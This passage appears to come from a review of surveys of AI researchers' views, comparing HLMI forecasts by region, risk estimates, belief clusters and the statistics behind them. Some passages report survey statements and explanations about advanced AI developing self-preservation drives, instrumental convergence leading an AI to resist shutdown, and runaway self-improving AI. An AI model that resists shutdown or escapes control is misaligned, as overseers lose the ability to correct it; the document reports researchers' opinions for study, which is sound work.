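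The same conversion for 2016 gives Asian forecasts about 65% shorter than North American ones, with a range of 47% to 77%. The ranges for the two years overlap, so the gap may have shrunk between 2016 and 2019, or the 2016 sample may have exaggerated it by chance. The two surveys also used different definitions and controls. Together, they support the direction of the difference much more strongly than its size.

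Zhang and colleagues also wrote to all 352 people who had answered in 2016, which they believe was the first time anyone had resurveyed the same people for an AI forecast. They received 84 replies and could match 49 people's forecasts across the two surveys. This group's combined date for HLMI, based on the original question both times, moved from 2062 to 2076, but with so few people the change was not statistically significant.

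Too few Asian respondents replied to the re-interviews to show whether Asian and North American researchers were moving towards each other. They made up 14% of those who answered again and 29% of those who did not. If the 49 matched people had the same mix as the 84 who replied, only about seven of them had studied in Asia. The 14-year shift therefore mostly reflects the answers of researchers from other regions.

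The 2019 questionnaire also covered the ethics and governance of AI, and the team published those answers separately from the forecasts.

### The gap in 2022 and 2023

Grace and colleagues report that the Asian group expected HLMI significantly sooner than the North American group in 2016, 2022 and 2023, the three ESPAI rounds with published results. They do not give the size of the 2022 gap in their main text.

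In the 2023 survey, forecasts from the Asian group differed by 11 years from those of all other regions combined. This figure is not directly comparable with the 44-year gap from 2016, which was between Asia and North America alone. North Americans gave especially late forecasts in 2016 and Europeans were in between, so the gap between Asia and all other regions must have been smaller than 44 years. It therefore shrank by less than three-quarters between the two surveys.

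The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much smaller the gap is. In 2016, the forecast date was 45 years away for the whole sample and 30 years away for the Asian group, which made up about a third of respondents. If group dates average out in proportion to group size, which is only approximately true, everyone else's date was about 52 years away, a gap of about 22 years.

The same method works for 2023, when the whole sample's forecast date was 24 years away and the Asian group made up 39% of respondents whose region is known. If the gap between the Asian group and everyone else was 11 years, the forecast date was about 17 years away for the Asian group and 28 for everyone else.

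Measured in years, the gap between the Asian forecast and everyone else's seems to have halved, but it has hardly changed as a proportion. The Asian forecast was about 43% shorter in 2016 and 39% shorter in 2023. Most of the apparent convergence could be a result of everyone expecting HLMI sooner. If one group expects an event in 10 years and another in 20, and both later halve their forecasts, the gap falls from 10 years to 5, but the first forecast is still half as long as the second.

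The effect of the question's form is a useful comparison for these differences, because the form should not change people's forecasts. The table shows how many times longer respondents outside Asia expected HLMI to take than respondents from Asia, and how many times longer people who were given dates expected it to take than people who were given probabilities.

| Survey | Outside Asia compared with Asia | Dates compared with probabilities |
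|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | 2.9 times (North America only) | 1.4 times |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 1.6 times (North America only) | 1.8 times |
| ESPAI 2023 | About 1.6 times (all other regions) | 2.0 times |

In the 2016 survey, a respondent's region affected their forecast much more than the form of the question did. In the two later surveys, region still made a difference, but slightly less than the form of the question.

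The regional mix also affects ESPAI's worldwide forecast, although not by much. Asia's share of respondents rose from about 33% to 39% between 2016 and 2023. Because their forecasts are 11 to 22 years shorter, this increase would make the overall date about a year earlier. The date actually moved 14 years, from 2061 to 2047, so researchers must have changed their minds or newer researchers must think differently from older ones. AI Impacts notes that people who studied in Asia were somewhat less likely than others to answer in 2023.

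The regional groups are broad. The Asian group combines China, India, Japan, South Korea and many other countries whose AI industries and public debates have little in common. The main reports of these surveys give results for individual countries only in the 2016 comparison of China and the United States. Africa, South America, Oceania and the Middle East together supplied only 72 of the HLMI forecasts in 2023, too few for any firm conclusion.

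### Hopes for HLMI in 2023

The preprint by Grace and colleagues gives regional medians for the question in which people divided 100% among five long-run outcomes of HLMI. The third regional group, "other location", presumably includes Europe.

| Outcome | Asia | North America | Other location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 15% | 10% | 10% |
| On balance good | 30% | 25% | 25% |
| Neutral | 20% | 20% | 20% |
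| On balance bad | 10% | 15% | 17.5% |
| Extremely bad (such as extinction) | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The columns do not add up to 100%, although each respondent's answers had to, because the team took the median of each row separately. Suppose three people divide 100% among three outcomes, and each gives 60% to a different outcome and 20% to the other two. Every outcome has a median of 20%, so the medians add up to 60%. A column is therefore not the opinion of a typical researcher from that region, and may not match anyone's answers.

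With that caution in mind, researchers who had studied in Asia were more optimistic than the North American group. Their medians were five percentage points higher for each of the two good outcomes and five points lower for "on balance bad". These differences are small. For the good outcomes, the gap between industry and university researchers was nearly as large, with medians of 12.75% and 30% in industry compared with 10% and 25% in universities.

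Opinion has also varied more over time than by region. The worldwide median probability of an extremely good outcome was 20% in 2016 and 2019 but 10% in 2022 and 2023. Even the more hopeful Asian group in 2023 gave this outcome a lower probability than the average respondent did in 2016.

### Why the same group can look more worried

The regional order changes on the separate question about extinction, where the median was 10% in the Asian group and 5% in both the North American and European groups. Grace and colleagues do not say whether these figures come from one of the question's three versions or from all three combined.

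Part of the explanation could be that Asian respondents expect HLMI sooner. Respondents had to assume that HLMI will exist when they answered the question about long-run effects, but not when they answered the extinction question. North American respondents who doubt that HLMI will arrive might therefore lower their answers to the extinction question, while Asian respondents who are more confident would not.

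This cannot be the whole explanation. A person's overall estimate of the risk should be an average of two cases, weighted by how likely each one is:

P(extinction) = P(HLMI) × P(extinction if HLMI) + P(no HLMI) × P(extinction if no HLMI)

The Asian group's median estimate of the chance of extinction rose from 5% on the question that assumes HLMI to 10% on the one that does not. Confidence that HLMI will arrive could explain a smaller drop between the two questions than in the North American group, but not a rise. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 5% if HLMI arrives, and lower if it doesn't, can't consistently give an overall estimate above 5%, however sure they are that HLMI is coming.

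The questions also describe different outcomes. The extinction question includes permanent disempowerment, which some people may not consider extremely bad. A researcher might expect AI systems to take over all important decisions and run the world well. She could count this as disempowerment on one question and as a good outcome on the other, so her answers would seem both pessimistic and optimistic.

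The question format probably matters as well. On the question about long-run effects, respondents can raise the probability of disaster only by lowering that of another outcome. The extinction question stands alone, so it has no such constraint. In 2023, respondents as a whole gave a mean of 9% to extremely bad outcomes, but means of 14% to 19% on the three versions of the extinction question. The tendency to give higher answers to the extinction question is therefore not unique to Asia.

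Someone who thinks AI will be very powerful has reason to give higher probabilities to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. In 2023, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both. Similarly, the believers in the UCL survey were keener on fast development and more likely to name extinction as their main worry. But this explanation fits only some of the answers, because the Asian group's median for an extremely bad outcome was no higher than any other group's.

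### How a median jumps from 5% to 10%

The difference between 5% and 10% may also be much smaller than it looks. People who estimate the chance of extinction tend to choose round figures such as 1%, 5% or 10%, so a small difference in opinion can move the median from one round figure to the next.

Imagine two groups of 100 researchers who can choose from four answers:

| Answer | People in group A | People in group B |
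|---|---|---|
| 1% | 32 | 32 |
| 5% | 20 | 17 |
| 10% | 15 | 18 |
| 30% | 33 | 33 |
| **Median** | **5%** | **10%** |
| **Mean** | **12.7%** | **12.9%** |

The groups are identical except that three people in group B answered 10% instead of 5%. The median of 100 answers is halfway between the 50th and 51st when they are listed in order. In group A, 52 people answered 5% or less, so both middle answers are 5%. In group B, only 49 people did, so both are 10%. The three higher answers double the median but raise the mean by only 0.15 percentage points.

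The identical regional medians of 5% for an extremely bad outcome are weak evidence that researchers in different regions agree about it, because a median can stay the same when many answers change. For example, if 17 of the people in group A who answered 5% had answered 1% instead, the median would still be 5%.

ESPAI's results contain a jump like the one in the example. The median doubled between two versions of the extinction question, though the share of respondents who answered at least 10% differed by only four percentage points. On the version about AI advances in general, 47% answered at least 10%, and the median was 5%. On the version about humans failing to control AI, 51% answered at least 10%, and the median was 10%.

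The regional medians therefore show only that about half or more of the Asian group answered 10% or higher, while fewer than half of the North American and European groups did. The difference between these shares could be 20 percentage points or two. If the figures come from the most widely used version of the question, about 500 people in the Asian group answered it, and chance could move their share by about four points in either direction.

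The same problem affects the question about long-run effects, where each difference between Asia and North America is exactly five points, the step from one round figure to the next. The differences all point towards greater optimism in Asia, but they are not independent evidence, because each person's answers must add up to 100%. Anyone who gives a good outcome a higher probability must give another outcome a lower one.

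A better comparison would show the share of each region's respondents who answered 10% or higher. Grace and colleagues have released anonymised data, so other researchers may be able to calculate these shares if the files include region. They should also check the published medians, because two results in the same appendix cannot both be right. In one table, 71% of the respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of very advanced AI gave an extremely bad outcome a probability above 10%, but the next table gives that group's median as 5%.

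## Surveys of linked beliefs about AGI and risk

In the UCL survey, researchers who thought AGI inevitable named existential risk more often than those who did not, but their answers don't explain why. One way to find out is to ask the same people about several related beliefs, such as whether AGI is close, whether people could switch it off and whether its dangers are exaggerated. Field surveyed 111 experts in this way. A survey of AAAI members covered possible routes to AGI, and Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) studied how AI scientists combine their views of risks and benefits.

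### Field's 111 experts

Field emailed his survey to 1,090 people, and about 10% replied. Most recipients had written papers for NeurIPS. He also included about 100 PhD students in machine learning, about 20 of his LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the ERA:AI fellowship in Cambridge, where he was a fellow. Participants needed either graduate-level coursework in machine learning or a year of professional experience, so some may never have published a paper.

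The groups he compared are very small. His occupation percentages are consistent with a total of 86 people: 57 academics, 14 people in industry, 8 safety researchers and 7 others. Only seven of the eight safety researchers seem to have rated the statements, because all nine of their average scores match a multiple of one-seventh.

Field took his definition of AGI from Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that works on risks from advanced AI. The definition requires AI to do research better than the best human scientists, so someone could say AGI is far away and still expect very capable AI soon.

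The statements came from interviews about the case for existential risk that the researcher Vael Gates held with around 100 AI experts in 2022. Field used the language model Claude to extract the main objections and replies from 42 of the interviews, and turned the top nine into statements to rate. The table shows how many respondents agreed with each statement, and each group's average score from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

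| Statement (shortened) | All who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
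| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Some AIs may have welfare that we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |

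The safety researchers thought AGI was closer, were more confident that existing methods could produce it and firmly rejected the idea that catastrophic risks are overstated. They scored 1.7 points below the academics on that last statement, a difference too large to attribute to chance even with only seven safety researchers. But most of them came from a single fellowship, so they may not be typical of safety researchers elsewhere. The academics and the people in industry gave similar answers, and with only 14 people in industry, the differences between those two groups on these three statements are weak evidence of any real disagreement.

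At least a fifth of respondents must have given two answers that seem contradictory, since 43% thought catastrophic risks were overstated and 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about them. They may have thought that a risk can be exaggerated and still deserve attention, or they may have had different catastrophes in mind. When Field asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one respondent answered that "it stems from rogue AI, and not slow structural harms to society".

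### Two clusters of beliefs

Field then measured which answers went together using the correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when one answer doesn't help predict another. He drew a network in which a line joins two beliefs if their correlation is at least 0.25 and unlikely to be due to chance.

The beliefs fell into two clusters, which Field calls "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". In the first, people who thought that future AIs will have no goals of their own also tended to think that we can turn them off and that catastrophic risks are overstated. In the second, people who expected AIs to develop drives for self-preservation also tended to think that researchers should worry about catastrophe.

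Responses split the same way by how soon people wanted AGI. Those who wanted it soon rated the off-switch statement 3.4 on average, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted it.

Field concludes that experts hold two distinct worldviews, and *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes the result as two polarised camps. The network can't show that experts divide this way, because it groups statements, not people. Height and weight are strongly correlated, but people don't divide into a tall, heavy group and a short, light one. Similarly, the network would look much the same even if most respondents were somewhere between Field's two worldviews.

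Field limited the network to the five statements with the strongest correlations, which left out both statements about AGI's arrival. The strongest links were between beliefs about what advanced AI will be like and beliefs about whether people can control it.

Different expectations about control could help explain why UCL's believers in AGI were both keener on AI and more worried about extinction. Believers would have good reason to want AGI quickly if they expect a controllable tool, and to fear it if they expect an uncontrollable agent. UCL did not ask about control in this way, so the explanation remains untested.

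### Does unfamiliarity explain low concern?

Field also asked how well respondents knew four AI safety terms. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals. For example, a system told to cure a disease and a system told to make money would both do better if they had more computing power and nobody switched them off. If the idea is right, an AI could resist shutdown even if nobody had given it the goal of surviving.

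According to the paper's abstract, only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the detailed results 21% is the share who knew it well or knew a fair amount about it. About 16% knew a little, and the other 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. At least 37% had therefore heard of the term, and the true figure is probably higher, since the 63% includes anyone who had only heard of it.

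Field found that people who knew the safety terms tended to be more concerned, and suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. *The Economics of p(doom)* repeats this suggestion as a finding that experts disagree partly because they have had different exposure to safety ideas, but the evidence for this explanation is weak.

Respondents who knew about instrumental convergence were somewhat less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated (correlation −0.23). Squaring the correlation shows that this knowledge can account for about 5% of the variation in views on whether the risks are overstated, so the rest must have other sources.

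The largest difference Field reports is linked to familiarity with scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people. Among respondents who knew the term well or fairly well, 15% thought we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. But the first group had only about 25 people, so 15% is about four people. None of the seven safety researchers can have agreed, because their scores add up to only nine. If all seven knew the term, four of the other 18 people in the group agreed, or 22%. Without the safety researchers, the gap would fall from 26 points to 19, and it would depend on very few people.

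Even a strong correlation would not show whether reading about safety makes people worried or whether worried people read more about safety. Familiarity with a term is also a poor measure of exposure to the idea. About half of the respondents agreed that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. At least 30% of the sample must have agreed without knowing much about that term.

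A sceptic could use the same reasoning to say that concerned people worry because they don't understand how the systems work, since Field found that they knew slightly less about practical machine learning. O'Donovan and colleagues point out that scientists often attribute public mistrust of technology to ignorance, an explanation that social research has shown to be flawed. It is no more reliable for explaining why scientists disagree with each other.

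Only one part of Field's survey tested cause and effect. Each respondent read one of four short texts, assigned at random, and rated the nine statements before and after reading it. Three of the texts warned about advanced technology: an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy and a dramatic near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, a magazine article on the malicious use of AI, mentioned neither AGI nor extinction.

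Concern rose slightly after the reading, but no text had a statistically significant effect. The experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, since only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 per text. Five minutes of reading is also a poor substitute for knowing a field. This was the only direct test of Field's explanation, and it neither supported the explanation nor ruled it out.

### Doubts about current methods among AAAI members

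The AAAI survey was part of a report by 24 senior researchers, whom the association's president, Francesca Rossi, brought together between summer 2024 and spring 2025. Of the 475 respondents, 67% were academic and 19% corporate, and about a fifth were students (AAAI, 2025). North America accounted for 53% of respondents, Asia for 20% and Europe for 19%.

O'Donovan and colleagues report that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. When asked to choose a priority, 77% chose AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, and 23% chose the direct pursuit of AGI.

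These percentages may come from far fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. About 55% chose the questions on reasoning, and 31% chose those on robots and other AI with a physical body. The percentages in the ethics and safety chapter, such as 71.88% and 60.62%, are consistent with 160 respondents. If a similar number answered the AGI questions, the margin of error on the 76% would be about seven percentage points.

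AAAI's members may also be unusually doubtful about neural networks, the technology behind today's leading systems. In the chapter on reasoning, 62% thought at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to come from symbolic AI, an older approach that represents knowledge as explicit rules and logic. According to RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025), 84% of respondents thought neural networks alone were not enough for AGI. But doubts about current methods were also common in Field's survey, where only 27% of respondents thought existing paradigms could produce AGI, even though most of their names came from a conference dominated by neural networks.

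The 76% figure is compatible with the UCL result that 51% of researchers think AGI is inevitable. UCL did not ask how AGI would be achieved, so a researcher can doubt that scaling up will produce AGI and still expect it by another route.

If the same people had answered both questions with these results, many of them would have had to hold exactly this view:

51% + 76% − 100% = 27%

At least 27% would think both that AGI is inevitable and that scaling up is unlikely to produce it, which would be more than half of those who call AGI inevitable. The two samples are different, so the figure is only an illustration, but it shows that both results can be true without anyone being inconsistent.

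The 77% is also compatible with belief in AGI because it concerns what researchers should aim for, not what will happen. Someone who is sure that AGI is coming might choose the acceptable balance of risk and benefit because the stakes are so high. Putting safety first also did not generally mean wanting the research to stop. RTInsights reports that most respondents did not support halting AGI research until people can fully control such systems, either because they opposed a halt or because they thought nobody could enforce one.

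"Current approaches" meant the systems of 2024 and early 2025. The phrase would describe different systems in late 2026, so the 76% figure is a poor guide to how AAAI members would answer today.

### Sorting scientists into types

Bao, Calice and Brossard measured how 2,352 AI scientists weigh ordinary risks and benefits together, which neither Field nor AAAI did. They used latent profile analysis, which assumes that the sample contains a few hidden types of people, each with its own typical pattern of answers. A computer finds the set of patterns that best fits everyone's answers and estimates how likely each person is to belong to each type. The researchers decide how many types to keep, partly by comparing how well different numbers of types fit the answers, and name them.

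Suppose scientists rate AI's benefits and risks from 1 to 7. If many rate both close to 6, the method will find a type with those ratings. If many others rate benefits close to 6 and risks close to 2, it will find a second type. Someone who rates benefits 5 and risks 4 falls between the two, and the method assigns that person a probability of belonging to each.

Bao (2022), in *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*, had already sorted scientists with a related method. It almost certainly used the same survey, because the number of respondents, response rate and sampling method are identical. The table compares both results with the shares O'Donovan and colleagues report for the public.

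| Type | Benefits | Risks | Scientists, 2025 article | Public, 2025 article | Scientists, Bao's earlier sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | High | High | 40.9% | 21.2% | 41% |
| Ambiguous | Medium | Medium | 28.8% | 45.9% | 9% |
| Positive | High | Low | 20.6% | 4.4% | 23% |
| Sceptical | Low | High | 9.5% | 25.3% | 21% |
| Indifferent | Low | Low | 0.2% | 3.1% | 6% |

Ambivalent scientists were the largest type in both versions, at about 41%. The ambiguous and sceptical shares depend heavily on the method. In the earlier version, Bao merged the seven possible answers into three and left out two of the ten questions, and the sceptical share was more than twice as large. The figure of 9.5% may therefore not be a reliable estimate of the proportion of AI scientists who are sceptical about AI.

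All of the scientists worked at US institutions and answered in March and April 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. The ten questions came from *Whose AI?*, an earlier study in which Bao, Krause and colleagues sorted 2,700 American adults in a similar way. They covered benefits such as better health and a stronger economy, and risks such as job losses, threats to personal liberty and some people having too much power. None mentioned AGI or extinction.

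The types therefore can't show directly whether belief in AGI affects views on risk, but they do show that many scientists combine high hopes with serious worries, as UCL's believers in AGI did as a group. Bao also found that scientists' ratings of AI's benefits barely predicted their ratings of its risks, accounting for less than 1% of the variation.

### Three explanations for the link

The most direct explanation is that belief in AGI changes which risks seem real. Someone who thinks machines will never match people has little reason to fear an AI takeover. If this is right, believers and doubters should differ mainly over risks that depend on very capable AI, and much less over bias or misinformation. A person who changes their mind about AGI should also later change their mind about the risk of extinction.

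This explanation fits the UCL survey's gap over existential risk but not its gap over privacy. Field's results also suggest that belief in AGI only partly explains concern about risk, since someone who expects AGI but trusts that it can be switched off has little reason to worry. The explanation would then predict a strong link between belief in AGI and concern among people who doubt that AGI can be controlled, and a weak link among everyone else.

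Another possibility is that people's existing attitudes towards AI drive both beliefs. An enthusiast might accept that AGI is coming and play down the dangers, while someone who dislikes AI might doubt that AGI is coming and emphasize the dangers. If so, people who believe in AGI should see more benefits and fewer risks of every kind.

The UCL results support only half of that prediction. Believers saw more benefit overall, as Tech Brew reports, but they also named extinction more often. In Bao's data, risks and benefits were almost unrelated, which is further evidence against a single scale from enthusiasm to hostility. Prior values matter a little. Politically conservative scientists, and those who thought scientists know best what is good for the public, saw somewhat more benefit and less risk. Together, the values Bao measured added about 5 percentage points to the share of variation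 in risk ratings that her model explained, and about 9 points for benefits.

Another prior attitude is harder to dismiss. Some people may feel that AI is momentous, which could make AGI, huge benefits and extinction all seem more plausible to them. Their answers would then follow the same pattern as if belief in AGI were the cause. Researchers could tell the two causes apart only by persuading these people that AGI was much further away. Their fear of extinction should fall if it came from their belief about AGI, but not if both came from a general sense of AI's importance.

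The third explanation is that people choose jobs and colleagues who share their views. A student who worries about AGI might apply for a safety fellowship, meet others who worry and learn their arguments. Another might join a group that regards talk of AGI as science fiction. According to AAAI, such a divide developed after several periods when AI failed to live up to its promises. Academic researchers learned to avoid speculating about the future, and people outside the field, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, did so instead. A researcher who absorbed this caution might reject both the claim that AGI is inevitable and the idea that AI could cause extinction, without having reasoned from one to the other.

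If colleagues and career choices mainly explain the link between beliefs about AGI and beliefs about risk, the link should be strong across the whole field but weak among people in the same kind of group. Karanam found that respondents in academia and industry named existential risk equally often in the UCL survey, but this doesn't settle the question because both sectors contain safety teams and people who think AGI is nonsense.

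Field's published averages allow a rough check. Suppose that, among safety researchers and among everyone else, opinions about the off switch had nothing to do with opinions about whether risks are overstated. The two answers would still be correlated in the full sample, because the safety researchers, about 9% of those in the three main groups, scored much lower on both. They averaged 1.76 points less than the other two groups on overstated risks and 1.60 points less on the off switch. Dividing by the standard deviations, which measure how widely the answers spread, gives the correlation this would produce:

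(0.09 × 0.91 × 1.76 × 1.60) ÷ (1.19 × 1.32) ≈ 0.15

Seven respondents who had already chosen to work on AI safety could by themselves create a correlation of about 0.15 between the two beliefs. Field required 0.25 to draw a line in his network, so the beliefs must also have been connected among the other respondents. But those seven could account for a sizeable part of the weaker links. Recalculating the network for the academics alone would show how much.

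The three explanations can all be true, and a survey that questions people only once cannot separate them. It records that a person believes in AGI and fears extinction, but not which came first or whether a job or a colleague led to both. Asking the same researchers again a year or two later would show whether those who changed their minds about AGI went on to change their minds about risk. Even then, a striking new AI system might have changed both opinions.

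Organisers of safety fellowships could test whether colleagues affect how worried people are about AI by surveying all applicants before selection and again a year later. If the successful applicants were already worried when they applied, and became no more worried than those who narrowly missed a place, people's views would be shaping their choice of work. If the successful applicants became much more worried than the others, the fellowship would be the likelier cause.

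## Interviews, national surveys and public statements by country

Questionnaires rarely record why people hold a view, and international ones in English miss researchers who work mainly in another language. Interviews and national surveys can fill some of these gaps. Public statements show which opinions people will put their names to.

### Interviews about self-improving AI

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Field also surveyed the 111 experts. The interviews were about AI systems that can do AI research. Such a system could help build a better one, which could build a better one still, until progress no longer depended on people. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion.

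Twenty of the 25 interviewees named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. In 18 interviews, people worried that this automation would amplify all the other risks, and in 17 they feared that AI would develop faster than anyone could understand or control it.

The figure of 80% is less striking than it would be in a random sample, because the team looked for people who were likely to have thought about the subject. It found seven by searching for papers with phrases such as "recursive self-improvement", and eight through workshops on related topics. People who write papers about a possibility are more likely than the average researcher to think it matters.

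Participants' views divided most clearly by employer. Seven participants worked at frontier AI companies, four used to work at one, and nine were academics. Most of those at the companies thought steady improvement would lead to automated research, while academics more often expected obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough could remove.

The company researchers said that they regularly discussed self-improving AI at work and that their managers encouraged these discussions. One of them said that in academia "you can't talk about this" without risking funding. A PhD student said that anyone who raised the subject there might be "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". More university researchers may therefore be worried than say so publicly. Sceptical participants pointed out that companies that depend on investors, by contrast, have reasons to exaggerate what their systems will do.

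Company staff gave another explanation, saying that they had watched the systems improve at first hand and seen earlier objections fail. The four former employees had the same experience but have since left, so if experience mattered most, they should still agree with their old colleagues. Their views on the path to automated research were mixed, however. Four people are too few to settle the question, and some may have left because they already disagreed.

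There is much less evidence about countries, and Field and colleagues call it speculative. They identify only one participant, a professor, as working at a university in China. He said that when he posts about an intelligence explosion on the social network Weibo, people "don't think it's possible" or think it is "years ahead". He also said that Chinese AI companies mostly want to make money from applications. Field and colleagues report similar scepticism in Europe, particularly Germany and the UK, but the only person they quote is a PhD student from a neighbouring field, who said that Silicon Valley has a "completely different mindset".

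These remarks describe other people's opinions, and the replies on Weibo may not come from researchers. The professor's account of the replies also combines two different beliefs, that an intelligence explosion is impossible and that it is far away. The professor himself expected companies to try to remove people from the research process and warned that researchers would become irrelevant.

Scepticism in China can be consistent with ESPAI's finding that researchers who studied in Asia expect HLMI sooner than others do. Someone can expect machines to match people at every task by 2040 and still doubt that the machines will then improve themselves explosively. The groups also differ, since ESPAI's Asian group includes people who left for jobs in California.

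Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied China's peer-reviewed AI research. Its report, *China's Cognitive AI Research*, concludes that a broad segment of credible Chinese scholars is pursuing AGI in earnest, under a mandate to gain a "first mover advantage". Some of their interest may therefore be a response to funding.

In an interview summarised by CSET (*Song-Chun Zhu*), the Chinese AI expert Song-Chun Zhu also treats general AI as a serious goal, but like many AAAI members, he questions the current method. He argues that China should rely less on large language models and explore other approaches, such as modelling human cognition.

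### An earlier set of 97 interviews

Field took the statements for his survey from interviews that Vael Gates held in February and March 2022 with a less specialised group. Of the 97 researchers in the main analysis, 92 had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML. About three-quarters said at some point in the interview that humanity would eventually build AGI, which Gates described roughly as AI with the mental abilities to replace people in every current job.

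Gates also asked about the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Most people who accepted the argument expected AGI, but many who expected AGI rejected it. Belief in AGI therefore looks more like a precondition for this worry than a sufficient cause. Similarly, hardly anyone in the UCL survey who doubted AGI named existential risk as their main worry, but most of those who believed in AGI didn't either.

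About five months later, 42 of the 82 people who answered a follow-up email said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. A long conversation may change minds more than the five minutes of reading in Field's experiment did. But the effect was self-reported, and the question did not cover whether people had become more or less worried.

Many of the interviewees had moved since their first degree, so grouping them by study or by work would give very different regional samples:

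| Country | Took first degree there | Worked there in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 27 | 57 |
| China | 11 | 4 |
| India | 11 | 0 or 1 |
| Canada | 6 | 9 |
| Germany | 5 | 2 |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 7 |

At least 30 of the 57 people who worked in the United States had taken their first degree elsewhere.

Interviewees who worked in Asia were somewhat less likely to say that AGI would happen (correlation −0.23, p = 0.03). One might expect the opposite from ESPAI's dates, but at most 16 interviewees worked in Asia. The analysis also seems to have tested at least 350 pairs of variables. About 18 of those would reach p < 0.05 by chance, and 17 did in one version of the analysis and 26 in another. None of the pairs that reached this threshold involved country of undergraduate study, which could mean that it made no difference or that nobody tested it.

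### A survey in China

*Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) reports a survey of people in China about "strong AI", defined as AI that matches or surpasses people in every aspect of intelligence. Zeng and Sun ran the survey online between May and July 2021, shared the link on the messaging app WeChat and received 1,032 valid responses.

Only about 300 of the respondents worked in AI, roughly half of them as scholars and half in research and development. The largest group (38%) came from professions outside science and scholarship. The respondents also included 63 experts with honours from leading Chinese AI and computing organisations, whose answers Zeng and Sun report separately.

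Of all respondents, 77% thought that people should develop strong AI, and 68% thought that it poses existential risks. Among the honoured experts, the figures were 79% and 72%, so at least 30 of the 63 experts must have given both answers. Like many of the American scientists in Bao's survey, these experts combined high hopes with serious worries, although they worried about human survival.

The 68% can't be compared with UCL's main worries or ESPAI's probabilities, because someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% could reasonably agree that strong AI poses existential risks. The survey also used an open link, so nobody knows how many people saw it and did not respond. Zeng directs a research centre on AI ethics, and people who received the link from his team may have been unusually interested in the subject.

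Zeng and Sun also suggest that Chinese researchers expect strong AI later than researchers elsewhere, which would contradict ESPAI, but their comparison does not support this. They compare the roughly 88% of the AI professionals who chose a date up to and including the option "after 2120" with a survey outside China that put the 90% mark at about 2109. But "after 2120" has no upper limit, so the 88% is probably everyone who did not answer "never".

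### A survey in the United States

Between August and October 2024, the Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 AI experts living in the United States. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. 47% of the experts were more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 15% were more concerned than excited.

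The 56% is close to the 54% of UCL respondents who thought that AI has more benefits than risks, but the questions are different, so the similarity doesn't show that American researchers hold typical views. A person could expect AI to be good for the United States and bad for the rest of the world, or good for 20 years and dangerous after that.

The samples differ as well. Pew Research Center drew its list from authors and speakers at 21 conferences. These included NeurIPS but also business events such as the AI in Finance Summit New York, so a banker who gave a talk there could count as an expert. Pew removed people who lived outside the United States and emailed the remaining 7,933 whose addresses it could find. About 13% took part. Pew did not weight the answers, because there are no reliable figures on the makeup of the AI expert population, and it warns that the results represent only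 the people who responded.

Even if two national surveys used identical questions, differences in who answered could look like differences in opinion between countries. Among the experts Pew surveyed, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States. At those rates, a sample with 10% women would give an overall figure of about 60%, and one with 40% women would give about 52%. Two countries could therefore seem to differ by eight points even if neither men's views nor women's views differed between them.

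Pew also found that, among experts in the United States, six in ten of those at universities had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies.

### Calls for a slowdown and the Chinese response

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research. They wanted the world to have the option of slowing down, but did not call for a slowdown now. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

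The 1,171 signatures show that many people inside these companies take the danger seriously, but not that most do. They would represent 59% of those who had the chance to sign if that group numbered 2,000, but 6% if it numbered 20,000. Employees who did not sign may have disagreed, never seen the statement or worried about how signing would look.

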